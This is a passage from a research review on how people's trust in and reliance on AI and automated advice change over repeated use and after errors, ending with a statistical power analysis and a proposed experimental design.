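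Recovery may also slow down as it proceeds. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, and the third answer was wrong. Trust fell immediately, then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. On this curve, trust rises as much between the first and second good answers as between the eighth and sixteenth. An experiment that stops two or three trials after an error therefore measures only the fastest part of the recovery, and a straight line drawn through those trials would predict full recovery much too early. People's ratings of how reliable each answer was recovered far faster than their trust in the model, which means they were willing to accept that the current answer was right while remaining wary of the next one.

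### Repeated errors, explanations and apologies

Most of these experiments contain only one error or bad period, but a program in daily use will make repeated errors. Few researchers have followed reliance through a series of errors with enough good advice between them for it to recover. Most of the evidence comes from studies of robots and covers what people say about the robot, not how far they follow its advice.

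Research on robots suggests that trust becomes harder to restore with each failure. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews studies in which apologies, explanations and promises lost their power to restore people's belief in a robot's ability and integrity as violations accumulated. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) also reviews earlier research, in which people lost more trust when a robot promised to do better and then failed again than when it had not responded to the first failure. The promise probably raised their expectations, making the second failure more disappointing. A vendor who announces that an update has fixed a program's errors risks the same loss of trust if the program fails again.

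Explanations and apologies seem to restore trust better than promises. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* describes combining an explanation with an apology as one of the most effective ways to repair trust in a robot, and reports that detailed explanations work better than generic ones. It also describes a study in which robots restored more trust when they corrected their mistakes without asking than when they waited for the user's permission.

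An apology may restore people's opinion of how a robot communicates without restoring their belief that it is good at its job. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants rated a robot at the start, after a success, after a failure, after an apology and after a short period of reflection. After the apology, ratings of its communication recovered strongly, but ratings of its competence recovered only partly and those of its decision-making only modestly. Competence and decision-making matter most in an advisor, so these results suggest that a program's apology would do little for reliance until better advice followed.

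In the same experiment, participants aged 18 to 24 responded strongly to the apology but soon lost the trust they had regained, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it. A study that stopped straight after the apology would have counted both groups as recovered. The researchers also found that just two errors made people less willing to reallocate work.

Quick admissions of error may also help. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, participants built LEGO cars with instructions from an AI assistant based on a language model. They trusted the assistant more if it told them about its mistakes than if it made no attempt to repair trust, and early attempts tended to work better than late ones. The experiment on trivia questions compared confidence scores, explanations of what the system could do, and user feedback as remedies, and found no difference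 between them. Every participant received one of the three, so they may all have helped equally or all had no effect.

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of 162 people, participants generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error to rote or empathic ones. This preference doesn't show that their reliance recovered. Someone can like an explanation and still rely on the program less, partly because of what the explanation reveals about it.

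The little direct evidence suggests that a machine doesn't need more help than a human to regain trust. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent participants on a simulated military mission behind a virtual human or a robot that was supposed to warn them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation restored participants' belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, but the second restored only their belief in its ability. The study found no differences between the human and the robot.

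## Does longer experience make people check automated advice more or less?

Good advice can restore reliance after an error, but it may also make people less likely to look for the next one. After comparing the program's figure with the graph of past months twenty times and finding nothing wrong, the hospital planner would see little reason to compare them again. Failure to check, which is the older meaning of automation bias, could therefore grow with experience while the preference for a machine's advice fades.

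### Why people might check less

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two feedback loops. In the positive loop, correct recommendations raise trust, and people check less. Since the aid is usually right, they save effort without bad consequences, which encourages them to check even less. In the negative loop, a failure lowers trust and makes people check more. Manzey and colleagues expected failures to have a much stronger effect than correct recommendations. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, likewise attribute complacency to automation working properly for a long time before its first failure.

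Checking less can be sensible. Suppose a check takes one minute and always catches a mistake, while an unnoticed mistake wastes eight minutes. Checking then saves time on average only if the chance of a mistake is above one in eight. Consider the Bayesian planner who starts out expecting the program to be right 80% of the time and the doctor 50%, with each belief given the weight of ten trials. If both give only good advice, the planner should stop checking the program after seven recommendations and the doctor after 31. After 31 good recommendations from each, the gap between the two expectations has shrunk from 30 percentage points to about 7.

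If the program made a mistake right after those first seven recommendations, the planner should start checking again, but only until the program had given seven more good ones. The planner would have to find out about the mistake, though, and someone who has stopped checking learns of an error only if the outcome reveals it. Where feedback is poor, the negative loop may never start.

The judge-advisor design is not well suited to studying how much people check advice, because participants make their own estimate before seeing the advice, which is already a kind of check. At work, the recommendation often comes first, and people can accept it without forming their own view.

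### The life-support experiments

In Manzey and colleagues' two experiments, engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, such as a blocked or leaking valve, an alarm came on and an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each hidden until they clicked on it and then visible for ten seconds. The researchers measured how much students checked by the share of necessary readings they opened before ordering a repair. They had warned students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check it. The students also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

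In the first experiment, 56 students each attended two 4.5-hour sessions. Fourteen worked without a diagnostic aid, and 42 had one of three versions of the aid for three 40-minute blocks. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, although 13 of the 14 without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

Yet the students with an aid still opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, with no significant decline over the three blocks. They did open fewer readings that were useful but not essential, which looks more like efficiency than carelessness. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it did not slow down.

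The second experiment tested directly whether people are more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. The 88 students trained on two days and took the test on a third. They saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and half also saw a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many followed the critical wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the critical one | No earlier failure | Failure at the start |
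|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing an early failure seems to have protected students from following the critical diagnosis. Of the 44 who had seen one, 2 followed the diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Manzey and colleagues report a p-value below 0.03 for this difference, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.05.

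The longer run of correct diagnoses had no detectable effect. Six of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did after 20. This goes against the idea that errors become more likely the longer an aid has been correct, but the experiment was too small to rule it out. The 95% interval for the effect extends from about 16 percentage points fewer errors to 12 points more. Error rates also varied considerably between the two experiments. The most automated version of the aid misled 5 of 14 students in the first, after 18 correct diagnoses, and 3 of 22 in the second, after 20.

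Among the students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, checking also did not change significantly over four 30-minute blocks, whether or not they had experienced the early failure. Students who had experienced it opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. Some decline may already have happened before the first block, because everyone had practised with an aid that was always right. The training had also taught them exactly which readings to open, and most diagnoses needed only two to four.

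People may stop checking sooner when checking is harder. In the first experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, where they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that people accept fewer wrong recommendations when they put more effort into verification. They also cite earlier work in which people trusted automation too much when its output was hard to verify.

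The early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust. Trust fell sharply, and Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one failure. But the students kept checking almost everything even as their trust returned, whereas the Bayesian planner goes back to accepting advice unchecked after seven good recommendations. The students may have given the failure more weight than it has in the model, or kept checking out of habit. Either way, the result supports the researchers' suggestion that operators should experience failures during training.

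### Looking without seeing

Counting the readings that people open can overstate how carefully they check. In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation after the critical diagnosis and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the aid, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four could not report the contradictory information correctly. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower.

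Only one of the 11 remembered the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Only he fits what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias. The four who looked at the contradiction without noticing it had kept checking but had stopped paying attention to what they found. Such a change could develop over months of use without appearing in any record of what people clicked on or opened.

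### When is growing reliance a mistake?

People should usually rely on a good aid more the longer they use it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) separates over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Increased reliance is clearly justified if people accept more correct advice without accepting more wrong advice.

In many cases, users come to accept more of both the correct and the wrong recommendations. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. At first a user accepts 70% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, and later 90% and 60%. The user now accepts 81 correct recommendations instead of 63, but also six wrong ones instead of three. That is a good trade-off for glove orders but possibly a terrible one for drug doses. The overall acceptance rate rises from 66% to 87%, but that rate alone doesn't show the trade-off.

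People sometimes come to rely more on automated advice with experience, and are justified in doing so. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who could see how confident the AI was relied on it more in the third phase than in the second. They followed it more closely when it was right and relied on it less when it was wrong.

Whether people accept advice can also depend on how earlier advice turned out. Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, had people play rock-paper-scissors in sets of 50 rounds with an algorithm suggesting moves. After each round, players could see what would have happened if they had made the opposite decision about the advice. Early successes raised later acceptance and early errors lowered it. However, players who rejected advice tended to reject it again and often used it too little.

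Longer use can increase under-reliance. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who received continuous AI advice engaged with it less and less, including on questions where their own first answer was wrong and the advice would have helped. Acceptance declined less when the AI sometimes abstained from giving advice, though the evidence for this is borderline (p = 0.055).

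In the largest of these experiments to record checking directly, participants shifted towards the AI within about 20 minutes. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, gave 917 people three rounds of three questions and videos containing the answers. Most participants could also ask an AI assistant that had access to the videos. From the first round to the third, 10% fewer of them relied on watching the relevant part of a short video, and 15% more just asked the AI. For longer videos, the figures were 6% and 17%.

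While the assistant was accurate, skipping the relevant part was mostly a reasonable way to save time. People with a helpful assistant who skipped it were only 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate than those who watched it. Without an assistant, skipping it lowered accuracy by 30 to 37 points.

In the third round, Møller and colleagues replaced some people's assistant, without telling them, with one that gave plausible but wrong answers. Those who had not watched the relevant part of the video got about 20% of the questions right, roughly 30 percentage points less than people who had neither watched it nor had an AI. Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5. A minority became suspicious. The share of answers for which people asked the AI and then checked the video rose from 7.9% with the helpful assistant to 15.7% with the deceptive one for short videos, and from 9.9% to 13.8% for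 long videos.

Møller and colleagues attribute these accepted errors to trust formed in the earlier rounds. This is plausible, but no participant started with the deceptive assistant, so we can't tell how many would have believed it without two good rounds first.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions from a supposed AI, then 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Professional experience therefore offered some protection, but these averages don't show whether the radiologists became more or less willing to accept wrong suggestions as they read more mammograms.

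In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified pictures of tissue samples as healthy or diseased according to which colour of cell was more common. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same mixture of colours. Students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy made significantly more errors on the last five of these ten samples than on the first five.

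The students accepted more of the AI's errors over time with little accuracy to gain in return, because they already classified nearly all the other samples correctly. They knew the AI made mistakes, and on average estimated its error rate at 22%, when it was actually 17%. Students who had been told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong showed no similar rise in accepted errors.

The rise did not reappear in a second experiment with 198 people. People who received no warning again followed more of the wrong advice than those who received one, but errors did not change significantly over the series (p = 0.072), and the two groups showed no sign of changing differently. The first experiment shows that people can come to accept more errors within an hour, but the second makes it doubtful that this is typical.

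People may not always correct such mistakes partly because they don't see the outcomes. In Vicente and Matute's study, participants received feedback during practice but not during the main task, so they had to detect the AI's errors by eye. Lack of knowledge also matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, advisors were just as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones if people lacked confidence in their own knowledge. Accepted errors are therefore most likely to accumulate on unfamiliar subjects, where people can neither check the advice by eye nor learn from the outcome.

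### Longer use outside the laboratory

AI agents that write software may ask a user to approve dozens of commands in a day, so users have many chances to become less careful about checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of the company's own product in which 1,053 paid testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

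Users seem to supervise such an agent differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of the same product let it proceed without any individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users.

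These users may have changed how they check, from inspecting every step to watching for signs of trouble, rather than simply checking less. The product also improved over time, and experienced users gave it more ambitious tasks. People who found it unreliable may have quit long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody's habits had changed. Without a count of the errors that users let through, we can't tell whether their greater reliance was justified.

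*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites earlier research on writing and analysis in which people relied more on generative AI, and put in less effort, the longer they used it. The drop in effort could mean that they checked its output less, but it doesn't show that they accepted more errors.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. In the last survey, participants solved 95% of the simplest problems correctly but only 48% of the most complex, and they were much more confident in their solutions to the complex ones than their accuracy warranted. Each survey had only 21 to 36 participants, the group was not the same each time, and the study had no comparison group. The rise in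 use is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the same people were checking less.

### What about a human advisor, or a new one?

Manzey and colleagues, Møller and colleagues, and Vicente and Matute all compared people with an aid to people without one in at least some of their experiments, but none included a human advisor. If people come to accept more of an AI's errors over time, the same might happen just as fast with an equally reliable colleague, because a long run of good advice makes checking seem unnecessary whoever gives it. These experiments therefore can't show whether automation bias, in the sense of a preference for machines, faded, grew or existed at all.

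The luggage experiment by Goodyear and colleagues included both kinds of advisor, but the advisors were wrong so often that we can infer little from the result about how people treat an advisor that has been right for weeks.

Of the three groups, only Møller and colleagues replaced the aid, and they didn't tell participants, who therefore had no reason to start checking again. An announcement might have given them a reason, since a new advisor has no track record, but people who see the replacement as an update may continue to trust it as they trusted the old version.

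People may also keep making an old aid's mistakes after it is gone. In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute switched off the AI after 60 samples and had the students continue alone. Students who had received no information about the AI's accuracy misclassified 19% of the samples on which it had always been wrong, compared with 3% of equally hard samples on which it had been right. People who have learned an old program's mistakes this way may reject a better program's correct advice on the cases the old one got wrong.

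## What can an experiment of ten or twenty trials show about change over time?

Records of longer use mix changes in people's habits with changes in the product and in who still uses it. A short experiment can separate these because the researchers control the advice and randomly assign the labels people see. Prahl gave the doctor's advice and the program's the same accuracy, so greater accuracy could not lead people to rely on one more than the other.

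This is harder when real people and real machines give the advice. In the fourth experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants adopted a language model's answer 83% of the time and another participant's answer 65% of the time. But the model and the human advisors wrote their own arguments, so the gap may reflect more persuasive arguments as well as greater trust in machines.

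A short series also encourages researchers to look at single decisions, which can show differences that averages over long blocks hide. Suppose people give a program's advice 0.15 more weight than a doctor's on the first two trials and the same weight afterwards. Over a block of 25 trials, the average gap is 0.15 × 2 ÷ 25, or 0.012. If people's answers vary about as much as they did in Prahl's hospital experiment, researchers would need roughly 3,650 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If they averaged only the first two trials, they would need about 60 per group.

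Long blocks are better for detecting a small preference that lasts. Detecting a steady gap of 0.05 would take about 210 people per group over 25 trials, but about 910 on a single trial. Researchers should choose the block before they see the data, because picking the trials with the largest gap exaggerates it.

### Separating the possible causes

By the eleventh forecast, Prahl's participants had practised the task and may have been getting tired. They all met a new advisor at the same point and received its first bad advice six forecasts later. Practice, fatigue, the new advisor and the bad advice could each change how much people rely on advice. Prahl acknowledges that the effects of practice and of general trends in the use of advice are difficult to model without a group that kept its advisor.

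Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, explain that people's responses can change simply because they get used to an experiment. Studies of change therefore need a control group that differs only in the factor of interest. In the hospital task, people who keep their doctor should still fill in the questionnaire halfway through and read a message saying that the same doctor will advise on the remaining forecasts. Otherwise, the effects of the pause and the questionnaire could be mistaken for effects of the new advisor.

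Each possible cause needs its own comparison:

| Possible cause of a change in reliance | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Practice and fatigue together | Later and earlier forecasts among people who keep their advisor |
| Novelty of any new advisor | A new doctor and a doctor who stays on |
| A fading preference for programs | A new program and a new doctor at each forecast, after the same type of predecessor |
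| The type of predecessor | A new program after a doctor and a new program after another program |
| Bad advice | People who receive it and people who receive only good advice at the same point |

For example, suppose three groups give a doctor's advice a weight of 0.50 on the tenth forecast. On the eleventh, the weight is 0.48 for people who keep the doctor, 0.42 for those who get a new doctor and 0.46 for those who get a program. Time on the task has lowered reliance by 0.02, and the novelty of a new advisor has lowered it by a further 0.06. People rely on the program 0.04 more than on the new doctor. Someone who looked only at the program group would see reliance fall by 0.04 and might conclude that people disliked the program.

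Even the advantage of 0.04 could arise either because people prefer programs or because they respond well to any change of type. Groups that start with a program can settle this. They would also rely more on a new program than on a new doctor if people prefer programs, but more on the new doctor if the change of type matters.

A group that keeps its advisor shows only the combined effect of practice and fatigue. The forecasts people make before seeing advice can help separate the two, since practice should make those forecasts more accurate and fatigue less accurate. A break can also help, because it reduces fatigue without removing practice. Researchers could also vary when the switch happens, so that some people get the new advisor after five forecasts and others after fifteen. If the preference depends on how new the advisor is, it should begin at the switch in both groups.

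Bad advice at a fixed point causes a similar problem. In Prahl's experiment, a fall in reliance on the seventh forecast after the switch could come partly from something else that happens at that stage. In the flood experiment by Leffrang and colleagues, the error came in the first round, so there was no earlier baseline. Researchers could solve both problems by giving some people no bad advice and the rest bad advice at different, randomly chosen times after the first few rounds.

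The choice of questions can also make reliance appear to change. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded people in 35% of disagreements on the fourth trial and 61% on the fifth. The increase came from the choice of question, not from renewed trust. The researchers had chosen the fifth question from those each person was least sure about, and people who are unsure are easier to persuade.

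Prahl put the graphs and scenarios into only four random orders. Bogert and colleagues found that people favour algorithms more on hard questions, so if several of these orders had a hard graph on the second forecast after the switch, that difficulty might explain why the program's advantage peaked there. A new random order for each participant would make this much less likely.

### Testing for a change between two trials

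Prahl found a significant advantage for the program on the second forecast after the switch but not on the third. Each test compared the advantage with zero, not with the advantage on the other forecast, so these results don't show that the advantage changed between the two.

*Banishing “Black/White Thinking”* gives a teaching example with made-up data. Drug A helps sick mice stay on a rotating rod 25 seconds longer and drug B 10 seconds longer, each with a standard error of 10 seconds. Drug A's effect is significant (p = 0.012) and drug B's is not (p = 0.32). But the difference between the drugs is 15 seconds with a standard error of about 14, so we can't conclude that drug A works better.

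Much larger differences in p-values can also be due to chance. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would consider strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would ignore. If the results come from identical experiments, the estimates differ by only about 1.1 times the standard error of their difference.

The same issue arose in the experiments with AI assistants. When participants learned the right answers, an assistant that had always been right moved their confidence 14 percentage points further than one that had been right half the time (p = 0.026). Without feedback, the difference was 4 points (p = 0.49). However, when the researchers tested directly whether feedback changed this difference, they found no significant effect (p = 0.135). Feedback did significantly affect the difference between the assistant that was always right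 and the one that was always wrong.

The direct test of whether one effect depends on another factor is called an interaction test. *Interaction effect* recommends it over separate comparisons of pairs. For a preference that may fade, a simple version is:

weight of advice = person's usual level + effect of the forecast + A × program + B × program × time

Here "program" is 1 for people with a program and 0 for people with a doctor, and "time" is 0 on the first forecast after the switch, 1 on the second and so on. A is the initial gap, and B is how much the gap changes with each forecast, so the test of whether the preference fades is whether B is below zero. For example, if A is 0.09 and B is −0.03, the gap closes on the fourth forecast.

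Answers from the same person are related, so if 100 people make 20 forecasts each, treating the 2,000 forecasts as independent would make the results look too certain. Makin and Orban de Xivry suggest a mixed-effects model, which includes each person's usual level and can estimate variation within and between people at the same time.

The simple model also assumes that the gap changes in a straight line. The best straight line through Prahl's first three gaps gives 0.15, 0.09 and 0.04, which misses the peak on the second forecast. Researchers can instead estimate a separate gap for each forecast, though each estimate is then less precise. If the gap shrinks smoothly, they could fit a curve to estimate how many forecasts the gap takes to halve, which would most directly answer how long the preference lasts.

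The model should have a separate term for the program's errors. In an exploratory analysis, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) related the weight people gave an AI's advice on one trial to what happened on the previous trial. Feedback generally raised the weight on the next trial, but the weight fell when following the advice had made someone's answer worse. A model of this kind can distinguish a preference that fades with time from one that ends when the program makes a mistake, especially if the mistakes come at different times for different people.

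To show that a gap has closed and not just narrowed, researchers need something like an equivalence test, because a non-significant result may only mean that the data are too imprecise, as *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* explains. They first decide what gap would be too small to matter, perhaps 0.05, and then test whether the true gap is smaller. If the gap really had closed, they would need about 990 people per group for an 80% chance of showing it with a single forecast, or about 300 if they averaged eight later forecasts.

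### How many people would it take?

The chance of detecting a real effect is the power of a test, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two groups on one trial, the approximate number of people needed in each is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ gap²

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 from 80% power. SD is the standard deviation, which was about 0.38 for single forecasts in Prahl's experiment. Detecting a gap of 0.09, close to the average gap over the first three forecasts in that experiment, would take about 280 people per group.

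Prahl compared groups of 73 and 82. If the true gap on a single forecast were 0.09, groups of that size would detect it only about 31% of the time. The observed gap would have to reach about 0.12 to be significant, so every significant result in the program's favour would overstate the true gap.

The number of people needed to detect a change between two trials depends on how strongly their answers on those trials correlate. If the same people tend to rely heavily on advice in both trials, subtracting one answer from the other removes much of the variation between people. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the variance of a person's change as 2 × SD² × (1 − r), where r is the correlation. The table shows how many people a study would need to detect a gap falling from 0.09 to zero between two trials.

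| Correlation between the two trials | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 560 |
| 0.2 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 280 |
| 0.8 | 110 |

When scores on two trials have a correlation of 0.5, testing for a change in the gap between groups takes as many people as testing the gap on one trial. Lower correlations require more people. At the correlation of about 0.2 in Prahl's data, a replication would need about 450 people per group. With groups the size of Prahl's, the chance of detecting the change would have been about 21%.

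Overestimating the correlation between repeated measurements can lead to an experiment with far too few participants. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* gives an example in which a power calculator returns a sample size of 52 at a correlation of 0.5 but only eight at 0.95. The required sample size also depends on the pattern of correlations, and *Selecting a sample size for studies with repeated measures* warns that some software makes oversimplified assumptions about this pattern. In an advice experiment, for example, two neighbouring forecasts may correlate more strongly than two forecasts a week apart.

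Adding trials can reduce the number of people an experiment needs, if researchers average the trials. In a calculation for drug studies, *Sample size variation in single-time post-dose assessment vs multi-time post-dose assessment* found that going from three time points to ten reduced the number needed from 258 people per group to 192 when the correlation was 0.4. Comparing only two of the time points did not reduce the number, however many others there were.

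For Prahl's task, comparing the average gap on the first two forecasts with the average gap on the next four would require about 170 people per group instead of 450, but only if the preference lasts for two forecasts. If it lasted for just one, averaging over the first two would halve the measured preference, and the same test would require about 670 people per group.

### A design that would answer the question

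A better experiment would have six groups. Four would cover the possible replacements (doctor to program, program to doctor, doctor to doctor and program to program), one would keep the doctor throughout, and one would keep the program. Each participant could make eight forecasts before the switch and 16 after it, which would take just under an hour at the pace Prahl allowed.

The advice would be good for the first six forecasts after the switch, so that researchers could see whether the preference faded before anyone saw the new advisor make a mistake. Half the people in each group would then receive one piece of bad advice at a random point between the seventh and tenth forecasts, followed by at least six forecasts with good advice in which to measure recovery. The other half would receive only good advice, for comparison.

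The first advisor should also give bad advice to only half the participants. Comparing how much each half then relies on a second program would directly test Prahl's carry-over explanation.

In the hospital experiment, half the people in each group, chosen at random, should see the true result after every forecast. If the preference fades only with feedback, people are probably learning from outcomes. If it fades just as quickly without feedback, practice or familiarity is a better explanation. The research on AI assistants first compared people with and without feedback across two experiments run at different times, then repeated the comparison in a third experiment that assigned feedback at random.

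With about 340 people in each group, or roughly 2,000 in all, researchers could detect a difference of at least 0.09 in early preference for a program between people whose previous advisor was a doctor and those whose previous advisor was a program. About 170 people per group would receive feedback, enough to test whether a gap of 0.09 fades.

On the first forecast, about 1,000 people would get advice from a program and 1,000 from a doctor. These groups are large enough to detect a gap of 0.05 between them when no one has had a previous advisor.

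Measuring reactions to errors would be harder, because only people with feedback reliably learn that the advice was bad. In each group, about 85 people with feedback would see an error and 85 would not, which would let researchers detect a drop in reliance of about 0.16 on the next forecast. Prahl found drops of 0.08 to 0.27, so researchers would probably detect the largest but miss the smallest. Combining groups would help them detect smaller drops but would hide differences between the groups.

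These numbers hold only if the effects are as large as in Prahl's data. If the true gap is 0.06, the experiment would need more than twice as many people. Testing so many factors also makes false positives more likely. Makin and Orban de Xivry note that an experiment with three factors, of two, three and three levels, has a 30% chance of producing at least one significant effect when none exists. Researchers should preregister the initial gap and its change over the first six forecasts as the main tests, and treat the rest as exploratory.

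Researchers would ask everyone to return a week later for eight more forecasts with the same advisor. By then people would be rested but still practised, so any drop in reliance caused by fatigue should have disappeared. The second session would also show whether a preference that had faded comes back after a break. Some people won't return, and if those who distrusted the program are more likely to stay away, reliance on it will seem to have recovered when it hasn't. Researchers can check for this by comparing first-session reliance between people who returned and people who didn't.
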